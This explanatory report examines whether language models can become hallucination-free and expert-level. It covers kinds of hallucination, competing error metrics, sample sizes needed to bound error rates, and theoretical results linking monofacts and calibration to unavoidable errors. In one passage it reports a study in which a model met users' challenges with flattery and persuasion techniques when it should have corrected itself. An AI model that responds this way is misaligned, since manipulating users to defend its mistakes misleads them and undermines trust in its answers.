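# Hallucination-free, expert-level AI: what it would require and how near current models are

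## What "hallucination-free" and "expert-level" mean

A hallucination-free, expert-level AI would be a generative AI system that never makes things up and does at least as well as an expert in whatever field a user asks about. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or code on request. This report focuses on large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their best-known defect is that they sometimes state falsehoods as fluently and confidently as they state facts. Researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations. Developers have made them rarer since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, but no one has eliminated them.

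A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that might come next, picks one (usually one of the likelier ones), adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during pretraining to improve the model's predictions of the next token in an enormous body of writing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this writing carries no labels marking statements as true or false. Later rounds of training turn the predictor into an assistant and remove many errors, but the basic procedure still has no step for looking up facts. When a model answers from its weights alone, it produces right and wrong dates by the same process. Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor and chief technology officer of an AI company,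 calls the models "plausibility engines" in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026). With retrieval, a search engine or database supplies documents for the model to draw on, but the model still writes its answer one token at a time.

### Kinds of hallucination

A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source it is attributed to. Unsupported statements are included because a true statement cited to a source that does not contain it will still mislead a lawyer or doctor who relies on the citation. OpenAI's definition, "plausible but false statements generated by language models", does not cover that case.

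The simplest kind of hallucination is a false statement about the world. OpenAI researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of their group, and got three different dates, all wrong.

A statement can also be unfaithful to its source. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* gives an example from HalluHard, a set of test conversations about law, research, medicine and programming. A model cited the right paper for a claim about another test, but invented part of what it attributed to the paper.

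Faulty reasoning produces falsehoods from true premises. Suppose a model has the correct dose of a drug, 15 mg per kilogram, and the patient's correct weight, 70 kg, but reports a total of 1,500 mg instead of 1,050 mg.

Fabrication means inventing something specific, such as a court case, a quotation, a reference or a software function. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times published a summer reading list that credited real authors with non-existent books. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) lists this among several such cases.

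These kinds of error overlap (an invented book is also a false statement about the world), but some are harder to catch than others. A reader can identify an invented title in seconds by searching a library catalogue. The reader has to read the source to catch a real reference that does not support the claim, and redo the reasoning to catch a reasoning error.

Being faithful to a source does not make a statement true, either. In *AI gets accurate*, Crovitz describes a website that ran a detailed story about the suicide of Benjamin Netanyahu's psychiatrist, who does not exist. The site had apparently used AI to rewrite a satirical article from 2010, so the story may have followed its source closely while being entirely false.

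The definition of hallucination excludes omissions and openly uncertain statements. Axios reports a Yale School of Medicine study in which first-year students revised their clinical notes with the help of AI drafts, and the drafts often left out important details such as how long a symptom had lasted. Every sentence in such a note may be true, but the note is still worse than a good doctor's, so the omission counts against expert-level performance. An openly uncertain statement such as "Possibly 1874, but check" does not present 1874 as fact, although a system that hedged every sentence this way would not be much use.

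### Why the two demands belong together

As an April Fools' joke in 2024, the database company Pinecone announced a model that had reached zero hallucinations. *Introducing the First Hallucination-Free LLM* (Liberty, 2024) describes "Luna", a product of "information-free training" that answered nearly every question with some version of "I don't know". Luna scored 0% on coding, task completion and usefulness. The joke's logic is sound, because a system that always abstains never fabricates. Abstention includes declining to answer, saying "I don't know" and asking for missing information. In IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*, Kate Soule, a product director at IBM, likewise says that a model whose only answer is "I don't know" is not very useful.

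A system that always answers fails in the opposite way, because it cannot know or find the answers to some questions. If no document records a person's birthday, a model that names a date anyway has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. In a milder case, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. One replied that it was a kind of statistical bandwidth, another that it was a closed-end investment fund, and the third that it meant "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none asked where the letters came from, as a reliable human assistant would have done.

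A model can easily avoid all hallucinations if it doesn't have to be useful, and it can score high while still often presenting guesses as facts. The hard part is scoring high without hallucinating.

An "expert-level" system has to match experts in the field of each question, so a general system has to match a cardiologist on hearts and a tax lawyer on tax. Experts work with libraries, records and colleagues, so a fair comparison lets both sides use what they would use at work. Experts also abstain, as when a good doctor refers a patient to another doctor or a good lawyer says that the case law is unsettled. Abstention therefore counts against a system only where an expert would have given a sound answer.

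"Hallucination-free" is a stricter demand than "expert-level", because even experts misremember and misquote. Read strictly, it rules out every false or unsupported statement. A weaker reading rules out all fabrication but allows other errors, as long as they occur no more often than experts make them. Under the weaker reading, a system could occasionally get a date wrong, as a historian does, but could never invent an archive.

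### What such a system would have to do

Spelled out, the two demands come to five abilities and a condition on the evidence:

- The system knows, or can find, as much as an expert in the field.
- It recognises what it does not know.
- It says so instead of guessing.
- It stays faithful to its sources, including when a source is long or contradicts what the model absorbed in training.
- It holds up on rare subjects, misleading questions and long inputs.
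- Somebody has checked enough answers, of the right kind, to show all of this.

Recognising ignorance is a different skill from having knowledge. It is usually called calibration, the agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model attaches 80% confidence to each of a thousand answers, about 800 of them are correct. A model with little knowledge can still be well calibrated. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori, where a small model with no Māori can simply say so, while a model with a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. The Decoder reports a similar finding from HalluHard. In an experiment with 350 short questions, models tended to abstain on questions about things the researchers had made up, but hallucinated far more often about real but obscure things, such as rarely cited papers or artworks in local galleries.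 The researchers attribute this to fragments of the obscure facts left by training, which are enough to trigger an answer but not to make it correct.

Calibration alone does not remove errors. If a perfectly calibrated model states as fact every claim it holds with 90% confidence, one in ten of those claims will be wrong. The model also has to act on its confidence, by abstaining or by telling the user how sure it is, which is why recognising ignorance and admitting it are listed separately.

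Misleading and long inputs get their own line because a model may do well on a short, clear question and badly in a real conversation. The model builds on the earlier turns of a chat, so an early mistake can become the premise of a later answer. Users also push back, sometimes rightly. Axios describes a Harvard study in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group tried to expose mistakes in a model's output, and the model responded with flattery and other persuasion techniques when it should have corrected itself.

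### Four ways of keeping score

A model can answer a short factual question correctly, answer it incorrectly, or abstain. Published "hallucination rates" differ mainly in their denominators, and the differences are large enough to reverse a ranking of models.

Accuracy is correct answers divided by all questions, so abstaining lowers it as much as an error does. Two other measures are the share of all questions answered wrongly and the share of given answers that are wrong, which excludes abstentions from the denominator. The AA hallucination rate, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, including abstentions. The table applies all four measures to invented models given the same 100 questions.

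| Invented model | Right / wrong / abstained | Accuracy | Share of all questions answered wrongly | Share of given answers that are wrong | AA hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 60 / 35 / 5 | 60% | 35% | 37% | 88% |
| Cautious model | 55 / 10 / 35 | 55% | 10% | 15% | 22% |
| Well-informed guesser | 95 / 5 / 0 | 95% | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Model that always abstains | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0% | 0% | undefined | 0% |

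The guesser scores higher on accuracy than the cautious model, although it makes three and a half times as many errors. The well-informed guesser has an AA hallucination rate of 100% even though it is wrong on only 5 questions in 100, because the AA rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and this model never abstains. Luna, in the last row, has a perfect score on two of the three error measures.

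Real models show the same reversal. OpenAI compares two of its own on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model's accuracy was two points higher, but 76% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 54% of the newer model's.

A fifth figure, the net score, is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, with abstentions counted as zero. The guesser scores 25 and the cautious model 45. Under this rule, guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is more likely to be right than wrong. Whether that threshold is appropriate depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues observe that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift.

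### What "never" means in numbers

A test can show that an error rate is probably below some limit, but not that it is exactly zero. If a system errs with probability *p* on each question, independently, the chance that it answers *n* questions without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which is the 95% upper limit on the error rate when checkers find no errors in *n* answers. An error-free run of 100 answers is therefore compatible with an error rate of 3%, and a run of 1,000 with 0.3%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, checkers need about 30,000 answers with no errors, or about 47,000 with one error.

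An expert who spends ten minutes on each answer would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years, to check 30,000 answers. The checking also has to be more reliable than the system. According to The Decoder, the SimpleQA benchmark itself has an estimated error rate of around 3%. A test with that many errors cannot be used to distinguish a system that errs once in 10,000 answers from one that errs once in 100. The limit that such a sample puts on the error rate also applies only to questions like those in the sample, so 30,000 correct answers about capital cities would not show how often the system errs on drug interactions.

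Even an error rate of 1 in 10,000 is not "never" for a popular product, since a service that gives a million answers a day would get a hundred of them wrong. Still, errors can be rare enough not to matter in practice. Suzuki makes both points in the title of *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. "Never" can then only mean "more rarely than some stated rate, on some stated kind of question", and the rate ought to depend on how much harm an error would do.

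The requirement is much stricter for long answers, because a report contains many claims and one wrong claim can spoil it. If a report makes 200 independent claims and each is 99.9% likely to be right, the chance that they are all right is 0.999^200, or about 82%. At 99% per claim, the chance falls to about 13%. A 95% chance of an error-free report requires an error rate of about 1 in 3,900 claims.

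Errors in a real report are not independent. They tend to cluster, because a model that misreads a document early on will build on the misreading. For a given error rate per claim, clustering means that more reports contain no errors and that the rest contain more errors each. The calculation is therefore a rough guide, but it explains how a model can score in the high nineties on short questions and still produce long documents that need checking line by line.

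### Claims to test

People in the industry have predicted the end of hallucinations several times, and some have said it has already happened. In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, posted that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Crovitz quotes the post and the replies. Gary Marcus, a scientist and persistent critic of language models, offered to bet $25,000 against the prediction and later wrote that Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" as a model that still errs 20% of the time. The definition, as Marcus reports it, matters a great deal because a model that gets each claim right 80% of the time would write a paragraph of ten independent claims without error only about one time in nine. It is also unclear whether the 20% is a share of all questions or only of those the model answers.

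Other forecasts from the period are loose in the same way. In The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025), Marcus recalls that the LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman offered in 2023 to bet any amount that hallucinations would go away in three months, then declined a wager of $100,000. In *ChatGPT at age two*, Marcus quotes a bet in very similar words, but on only a "human-expert rate within months", which is a much weaker claim than "go away". In Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says* (2024), a former Google researcher called the problem solvable within a year. Opinion was already divided in 2023, when *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will...* (O'Brien, 2023) reported the opposite view less than two months after Suleyman's post, with "This isn't fixable" in the headline.

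Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, said at the company's developer conference in May 2025 that he suspected "AI models probably hallucinate less than humans", though in more surprising ways. He also said that the comparison depends on the measure. Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) relays the remark from the technology site TechCrunch. Testing the claim would require asking people and models the same questions and allowing both to answer "I don't know". The result would also depend on which people were tested, because a model could beat the average adult on tax law and still fall well short of a tax lawyer. The surprising errors are a problem in themselves, since a reviewer who knows where people usually make mistakes may not look where a model makes them.

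The boldest claim came from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips train and run most of these models. The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI no longer hallucinates, apparently hallucinating himself* quotes him as saying in a February 2026 CNBC interview, "AI became super useful, no longer hallucinating." Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says AI Capital Spending Is Appropriate, Sustainable* (2026), which dates the interview to 6 February, quotes a milder line, that AI "has become useful and very capable". Huang had earlier said a solution was years away, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says solving AI hallucination problems is 'several years away'*.

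Taken literally, Huang's statement would be disproved by a single counterexample, and HalluHard reports many. The best configuration in that test, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated in about 30% of cases, on deliberately difficult questions. The Decoder grants that he may have meant "rarely enough that it's barely noticeable". That claim is harder to judge, because the errors users notice are a poor guide to how often a model is wrong. Axios reported three months later that obvious errors are easy to catch, but that readers miss those in plausible citations and mostly correct summaries.

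## Why learning facts from text produces errors

Some hallucinations come from falsehoods in the training text, because a model that learns to predict text also learns the text's mistakes. But Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, that even a model trained well on only true statements will produce false ones, at a rate that depends on how often facts recur in the text. They later generalized the result with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, in a paper that appeared as a preprint in September 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026.

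### Predicting text and stating facts

The 2023 paper gives the example of a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday at Salumeria because of its good reviews. People often post sentences like this, so a good predictor of text has to assign some probability to similar sentences it has never seen. A phone keyboard relies on this when it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna". When the same predictor is used to write, it produces lunch posts about as often as people do, but it has to fill in the person, the food, the place and the day, and almost every combination is false.

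The lunch is an arbitrary fact, meaning no rule connects it to other facts, so a model that has not seen it cannot work it out. But a model that has never seen the inequality 17 < 124,398 can still learn the rule behind it, and the proof gives no reason to expect errors in arithmetic.

The proof applies to models that are calibrated in the sense that statements they give a certain probability appear in real text with that same probability, on average. This differs slightly from the usual sense, in which a model's confidence matches how often it is correct. A calibrated model can still hallucinate. If it has no information about someone's birthday, it may correctly give all dates equal probability, but when it generates text it outputs one specific date.

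### Estimating what the text left out

How often a model has to guess depends on how many facts are missing from its training text. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this from the text itself, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a sample of ten birthday mentions contains Einstein's four times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of three private citizens once each. If we remove one mention at a time, the removed birthday is missing from the other nine only when it belongs to a private citizen. That happens in three cases out of ten, so the chance that an eleventh mention will give a new birthday is about 30%.

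Statisticians call this chance the missing mass. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of items that appear exactly once, divided by the size of the sample. Ten mentions are too few for a reliable estimate, but the error shrinks quickly as the sample grows. With a million examples, the bound that Kalai and colleagues use guarantees, with 99% probability, that the estimate is within about 1.1 percentage points of the true value.

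Kalai and Vempala call a fact that appears exactly once in the training text a monofact. Their simplest bound, which holds with 99% probability for a training set of *n* documents, is

hallucination rate ≥ share of monofacts − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible false ones) − 7/√*n*

The last two terms are usually tiny because *n* is very large and most kinds of fact have far more false variants than true ones. If half of all lunch posts describe a lunch that no other post mentions, a calibrated model will make up about half of the lunch posts it writes.

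The same paper describes a calibrated model that hallucinates no more often than the share of monofacts, so the bound cannot be made much stronger in general. The model memorises every fact in the training text. It then either repeats one of them, which it does most of the time if monofacts are few, or picks at random from the statements it has not seen. It never gets a memorised fact wrong, even one it saw only once. Its errors concern facts the text left out, and the number of monofacts matters because it indicates how many of those there are.

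### Turning a generator into a classifier

The 2023 model generates text without being given a question, and it cannot abstain. Kalai and colleagues added questions and abstentions, and derived the result from the simpler task of telling valid statements from invalid ones.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" divides all plausible texts into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors, and assumes that the training text contains only valid ones. Suppose the texts are statements about the birthdays of 1,000 people who appear equally often in real writing. With 365 possible dates for each person, there are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. "I don't know" also counts as valid, so *V* contains 1,001 texts.

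The classification task is to decide whether a text is valid. Half of the test items are valid texts, drawn in proportion to how often they occur in real writing, and half are errors, drawn with equal probability from all 364,000. A classifier that rejects everything is therefore wrong half the time.

Any language model can do this task, because it assigns a probability to every text. It can accept a text if that probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors, and reject it otherwise. Within the error half of the test, each error comes up with probability 1/|*E*|, so a text to which the model gives a higher probability looks more like real writing than like a random error.

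Theorem 1 connects this task to generation:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

On the left, err is the probability that a text the model generates is an error. On the right, err_iiv is the misclassification rate on the "is it valid?" task. The ratio |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, which is about 1/364, or 0.3%, for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the difference between how often the model generates texts from above the threshold and how often those texts occur in real writing.

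The proof treats the two sides of the threshold separately. Above it, the classifier errs by accepting false texts. Each of these texts makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability greater than 1/|*E*|. These texts therefore add at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's.

Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the true texts it rejects. Suppose these make up 20% of real writing, and so 10% of the test. If the model is calibrated, 20% of its own output also falls below the threshold. Very little of that output can be true, because there are at most |*V*| valid texts below the threshold, each with a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, for a total of at most |*V*|/|*E*|. The rest must be errors. So the error rate is again about twice the misclassification rate, minus |*V*|/|*E*| and minus δ, the model's departure from calibration.

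The table applies the theorem to three invented models of the 1,000 birthdays.

| Invented model | err_iiv | δ | Lower bound on error rate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows no birthdays, guesses them all | 50% | 0 | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Knows 800, guesses the other 200 | 10% | 0 | 19.7% | 19.9% |
| Knows 800, abstains on the other 200 | 10% | 20% | none (below zero) | 0% |

The first two models show how tight the bound can be. The third has the same knowledge as the second and makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated because a fifth of its output is "I don't know", a phrase that never appears in its training text. In a talk on the OpenAI preprint, Vempala summed up the theorem as "if you can't distinguish valid from invalid, you will hallucinate". He then added that this cannot be literally true, since a model can always abstain, an exception the bound accounts for through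 the term δ.

### Why pretraining favours calibration

A model could thus avoid errors by being miscalibrated, but pretraining works against this. It minimises cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives lower probability to the text that actually occurs. If the model gives too little total probability to the texts above the threshold, multiplying their probabilities by a number slightly above 1 and then rescaling all probabilities to add up to 1 would reduce the penalty. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the size of the penalty's slope under this adjustment. The slope is zero at a minimum, so a model that has finished training and is flexible enough to make this adjustment should have a δ near zero.

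Some evidence suggests that real models behave this way. A chart in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 shows that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and noticeably less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers. The chart is only indirect support because, as Kalai and Vempala note, choosing among four options differs from generating free text.

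Adding many "I don't know" answers to the training text does not solve the problem in the setting that Kalai and colleagues analyse. Their calibrated model abstains on each question as often as the writers of that text did. But the writers abstained because of gaps in their own knowledge, which are no guide to the gaps in the model's. The model may therefore abstain on a birthday it has memorised and guess one it has never seen.

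### Birthdays and capitals

Theorem 1 leaves open how large the misclassification rate is. Theorem 3 settles this for arbitrary facts, which the paper now defines precisely: each question has a single right answer, drawn at random from a set of possible ones and independently of the answers to other questions. The training text contains *N* examples, each a question with either its right answer or an abstention. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the text answers exactly once, divided by *N*. With at least 99% probability,

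err ≥ sr − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where |*E*| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question, 364 for birthdays.

The main step in the proof is to change the order of events. Training gives no information about the answers that the text leaves out, so the proof can treat them as if they were drawn at random after training, when the model has already fixed which dates it will accept as valid for each person. The model is then wrong on half of the test whether it rejects every date, including the true one, or accepts every date, including all the false ones. Accepting some dates and rejecting others gives the same expected result. The misclassification rate is therefore at least about half the missing mass. Theorem 1 doubles this bound to give the missing mass itself, which the singleton rate estimates.

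If a model trains on a billion examples about birthdays, and 20% of them are the only mention of that person's birthday, the two correction terms are each about half a percentage point, so a perfectly calibrated model errs at least 18.9% of the time. The theorem also shows that some calibrated model errs at most 20.0% of the time, so the bound is close to the best possible. With only 10,000 examples, one of these terms grows to 90 percentage points, which makes the bound useless.

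The newer theorem also gives a much tighter bound for facts with few alternatives. The 2023 bound subtracts a term for the ratio of true to false statements. For birthdays, that term would be 300/364, or 82%, which is larger than almost any realistic share of monofacts. The corresponding term in Theorem 3 is 2/364.

These percentages are shares of all questions, assuming users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them. If users asked only about celebrities, whose birthdays appear many times, the model would err less often. Questions about private citizens known from a single obituary would raise the error rate.

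Country capitals are at the other extreme. Almost every capital appears many times in the training text, so the singleton rate is close to zero and the theorem gives no reason to expect errors. In practice, pretrained models rarely get capitals wrong.

### Errors from a poor model

Invented references to books and articles are among the best-known hallucinations, but they do not fit this pattern. Authors, publishers and libraries all advertise publications, so a typical title appears many times in the training text and few appear only once. Kalai and Vempala suggested that models may lack the capacity to store so many titles along with everything else. Kalai and colleagues likewise attribute the errors to how models represent such facts, and point out that a plain database built from the same training text would be more reliable.

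Theorem 1 also covers this cause, because a classifier can fail for lack of a good model as well as for lack of data. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, chose each word using only the two words before it. Such a model has to complete both "She lost it and was completely out of..." and "He lost it and was completely out of...", where the right endings are "her mind" and "his mind". It cannot tell the sentences apart because the last two words of both are "out of". For questions with one right answer among *C* choices and no option to abstain, Theorem 4 of the paper shows that the error rate is at least 2(1 − 1/*C*) times the lowest misclassification rate the model can achieve. Here *C* is 2 and the lowest misclassification rate is one half, so a trigram model gets at least half of these endings wrong, however much text it learns from.

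Some errors, such as miscounting letters, can disappear when developers build a better model, though even a better model cannot guess an unrecorded birthday. OpenAI describes asking DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 each time, and other chatbots gave answers as high as 7. The model receives the word as a few tokens, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

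### Testing the prediction

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the 2023 bound in two settings where they controlled how often each fact appeared. The first used bigram models, which predict each item from only the one before it and take so little compute that thousands can be trained. Each training fact consisted of an actor, a co-star, and a film's title, director, genre and year. They repeated some facts more than others to vary the share of monofacts, trained each model on 10,000 statements and had it generate 10,000 more. As the share of monofacts rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

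The effect is in the predicted direction, but its size needs explaining. For a perfectly calibrated model trained only on monofacts, the lower bound would be above 90%, so a hallucination rate of 50% can satisfy it only if the models were miscalibrated by about 40 points or more. Miao and Kearns report that miscalibration did grow with the share of monofacts, but they used the bound as a guide and did not strictly check the inequality.

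The second setting was closer to modern practice. The researchers wrote 10,000 synthetic biographies, each with a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. They used these to fine-tune (further train) two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, older language models from Google and OpenAI. The share of monofacts ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and models hallucinated less and learned faster when it was low.

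They also made models miscalibrated on purpose. With the share of monofacts fixed at about 28%, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times each during the last third of training. In the smaller T5 model, hallucinations fell by about 40% while accuracy on direct questions held roughly steady, though accuracy would have kept improving slowly without the repetition. The result supports the idea that calibration and hallucination are linked, but GPT-2 responded differently. Late repetition increased its hallucinations, and only repetition at the start reduced them, by 8–10%. Most current chatbots have the same basic design as GPT-2, so the 40% figure is a poor guide to what the method would do for them.

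Kalai and colleagues cite the study as largely corroborating their account. The published version lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", which match the initials and employers of Kalai and Vempala, so the study is not fully independent of them. The study's models are also tiny by current standards, and its facts are much tidier than those on the web.

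### Assumptions and scope

The 2023 proof assumes a static world, error-free training text, and at most one fact per document. Kalai and Vempala argue that relaxing these assumptions would usually make the model's task harder, but they concede that it could also help. For instance, several facts in one document might give the model clues that the proof rules out.

The most important assumption behind the bound is regularity, which roughly means that nothing in the training text makes one unseen statement likelier than another. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, examines how much the bound depends on the part of this assumption that concerns probabilities. Without that part, the bound weakens as the training text grows. Once the number of documents exceeds roughly the number of unseen candidate statements per true fact, about 364 for birthdays, the bound would no longer rule out eliminating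 hallucinations with enough text.

Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that the weaker version is useful only when false candidates vastly outnumber training documents. They defend regularity by limiting the claim to arbitrary facts, and they prove a version that allows some unseen statements to be likelier than others. They also accept that if people have predictable eating habits, a model can learn them and make up fewer lunches. The *Nature* paper still assumes regularity, because it defines arbitrary facts as having answers drawn independently at random. Theorem 1 does not need this assumption, but it does not give a hallucination rate by itself. The rate for a real body of text therefore depends on how much of it consists of arbitrary facts, which neither proof measures.

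A further limit, more important for the chatbots people use, is that the theorems predict errors only for models that are at least roughly calibrated. Calibration comes from pretraining, and later training can teach a model to abstain where it would otherwise guess, like the third model in the table. Theorem 1 still holds for such a model, but δ may be so large that the bound no longer implies any errors. In his talk on the OpenAI preprint, Vempala said that later training could in principle bring hallucination down to zero. Search can also prevent errors, because a birthday missing from the training text may be on a web page. It does not help when the fact is recorded nowhere, or when the model miscounts letters in the question.

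Kalai and Vempala warned in 2023 against reading their result as proof that hallucination is inevitable. Other researchers have made that stronger claim, based on computability theory. Kalai and colleagues describe hallucination as a product of training objectives and of tests that reward guessing, "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency". As a counterexample to inevitability, OpenAI's preprint describes a program that looks up answers in a question-and-answer database or computes them with a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". If the database is correct, the program never hallucinates, but it can answer only a fixed set of questions and well-formed sums.

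## Whether fabrication is mathematically unavoidable

Several theorists have concluded that no language model can be free of hallucination, despite counterexamples such as OpenAI's database program. Most of the conflict comes from definitions, because the theorists differ over what counts as an error, what the model may know about the world, and whether it may abstain.

### The diagonal argument

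*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines hallucination in a simplified "formal world", where a function *f* gives the one correct output for every input. A language model is any program that takes a text and always finishes with some output. It trains on a stream of inputs paired with their correct outputs, and each new pair may change its state. The model hallucinates with respect to *f* if, in each of its states, it gets at least one input wrong. To be free of hallucination, it would have to reach a state where it answers every input correctly after finitely many examples, whatever *f* is.

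The proof uses the diagonal method, with which Georg Cantor showed in the nineteenth century that there are more real numbers than whole numbers:

1. List every training state of every model under consideration as state 0, state 1, state 2 and so on. The list may be infinite, as long as a program can generate it.
2. List every possible question in the same way.
3. Write all the answers in a table, with a row for each state and a column for each question.
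4. Go down the diagonal and define the correct answer to each question as something other than the answer found there.

Suppose that all the answers are whole numbers, and that *f* adds 1 to each number on the diagonal.

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 0 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| State 1 | 4 | **2** | 9 |
| State 2 | 5 | 7 | **3** |
| Correct answer | 5 | 3 | 4 |

State 0 is wrong about question 0, state 1 about question 1, and so on. State 2 gets question 0 right but question 2 wrong. A program can compute *f* by running the models and changing their answers. The models can train on *f* without circularity because a state that has seen *j* examples never comes before position *j* in the list, so the answers it learned from are already fixed when its turn comes.

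A second version of the proof shows that every state makes infinitely many errors. It sets the correct answer to question *i* to differ from the answers of all the states from 0 to *i*, so state 20, for example, is wrong about question 20 and every later question. The list may contain just one model's states, so the result applies to any model, whatever its size, design or training. Xu and colleagues infer that a model cannot eliminate its own hallucinations by reasoning step by step or by checking its answers.

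### What the diagonal argument leaves open

The proof fixes the models first and then chooses a truth that contradicts them. It shows that every model would be wrong in some conceivable world, which may not be ours. Even a pocket calculator "hallucinates" in this sense, because some computable function gives 43 for 17 + 25. A separate paper, *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (Bowen Xu, 2025), illustrates the problem with a tester who asks a model for 1 + 1 and insists that the answer is 3, then changes it to 4 once the model has learned to say 3.

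Xu and colleagues reply that the formal world is part of the real one, and they name concrete problems that models cannot solve. One is to list every string of *n* characters from a two-letter alphabet, which for *n* = 50 means more than a thousand trillion strings. Another is to decide whether one statement of first-order logic follows from another, which no program can do correctly in every case.

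Human experts cannot do these things either. Bowen Xu points out that a model can say it is unable to solve the problem. In logic, a system could abstain unless it had a proof of its conclusion that a proof-checking program accepted. It would leave some questions open without making false claims.

In the formal world, "I don't know" counts as an error because it is not the output of *f*. Xu and colleagues discuss abstention separately, and grant that a model that never answers never hallucinates and that a model may refuse any number of questions before it answers one. But once it answers a question from outside its training data, they can use the diagonal method to construct a world in which that answer is wrong.

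This is a serious problem for a system whose only information about the truth is a list of examples, but much less serious for one with other sources. Xu and colleagues say that their main theorem does not apply to models with access to databases, search engines or calculators, though they leave open how well such aids work at scale. The diagonal argument can also be applied to the larger program formed by a model and its calculator, but contradicting that program's sums would require a world in which the calculator is wrong about arithmetic.

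The theorem also doesn't give an error rate, and a model that is wrong on infinitely many questions can still rarely make errors in use. Suppose users ask question 0 half the time, question 1 a quarter of the time, question 2 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that gets question 20 and every later question wrong would then err about once in a million questions asked.

Suzuki makes this reply in general form by measuring the probability that a model's output is not an acceptable answer, weighted by how often each input occurs. In Bowen Xu's summary, the proof shows that good enough data and suitable algorithms can bring this probability as close to zero as one likes. Errors in practice would then come from the data or the algorithms, not from the limits described by computability theory. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, however, good enough data must already cover nearly everything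 users will ask about.

Bowen Xu adds that real inputs have a limited length, so a large enough training set could contain them all. This is true only in principle, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 possible inputs of 100 tokens.

### Generating true statements without knowing the whole truth

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) sets an easier task, in which an algorithm only has to produce new valid statements. The task is a game played with a list of "languages", each an infinite set of strings. When the game is applied to hallucination, each language can stand for one possible set of all true statements. An adversary secretly picks a language *K* from the list and reveals its members one at a time, in any order that eventually includes them all. After each reveal, the algorithm outputs a string that the adversary has not yet shown.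 It succeeds if, from some finite step onwards, all its outputs belong to *K*. It sees no examples of strings outside *K* and gets no feedback on its outputs.

Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had studied a harder version, in which the algorithm must work out which language is *K*, and found it impossible for most interesting collections of languages. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generating valid strings is possible for every countable collection, meaning one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

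At step *t*, their algorithm looks at the first *t* languages and discards any that lack a string the adversary has already shown. It then keeps only those contained in every remaining language that comes earlier in the list. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) explains that this leaves a nested sequence, with each language contained in the one before. The algorithm outputs a new string from the innermost language.

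This works because the adversary must eventually reveal every member of *K*. All languages listed before *K* that lack any of its members are therefore eliminated after finitely many steps, and *K* then has a permanent place in the sequence. Every later language in the sequence is a subset of *K*, so every output from then on is valid, although the algorithm never detects that it has reached this point.

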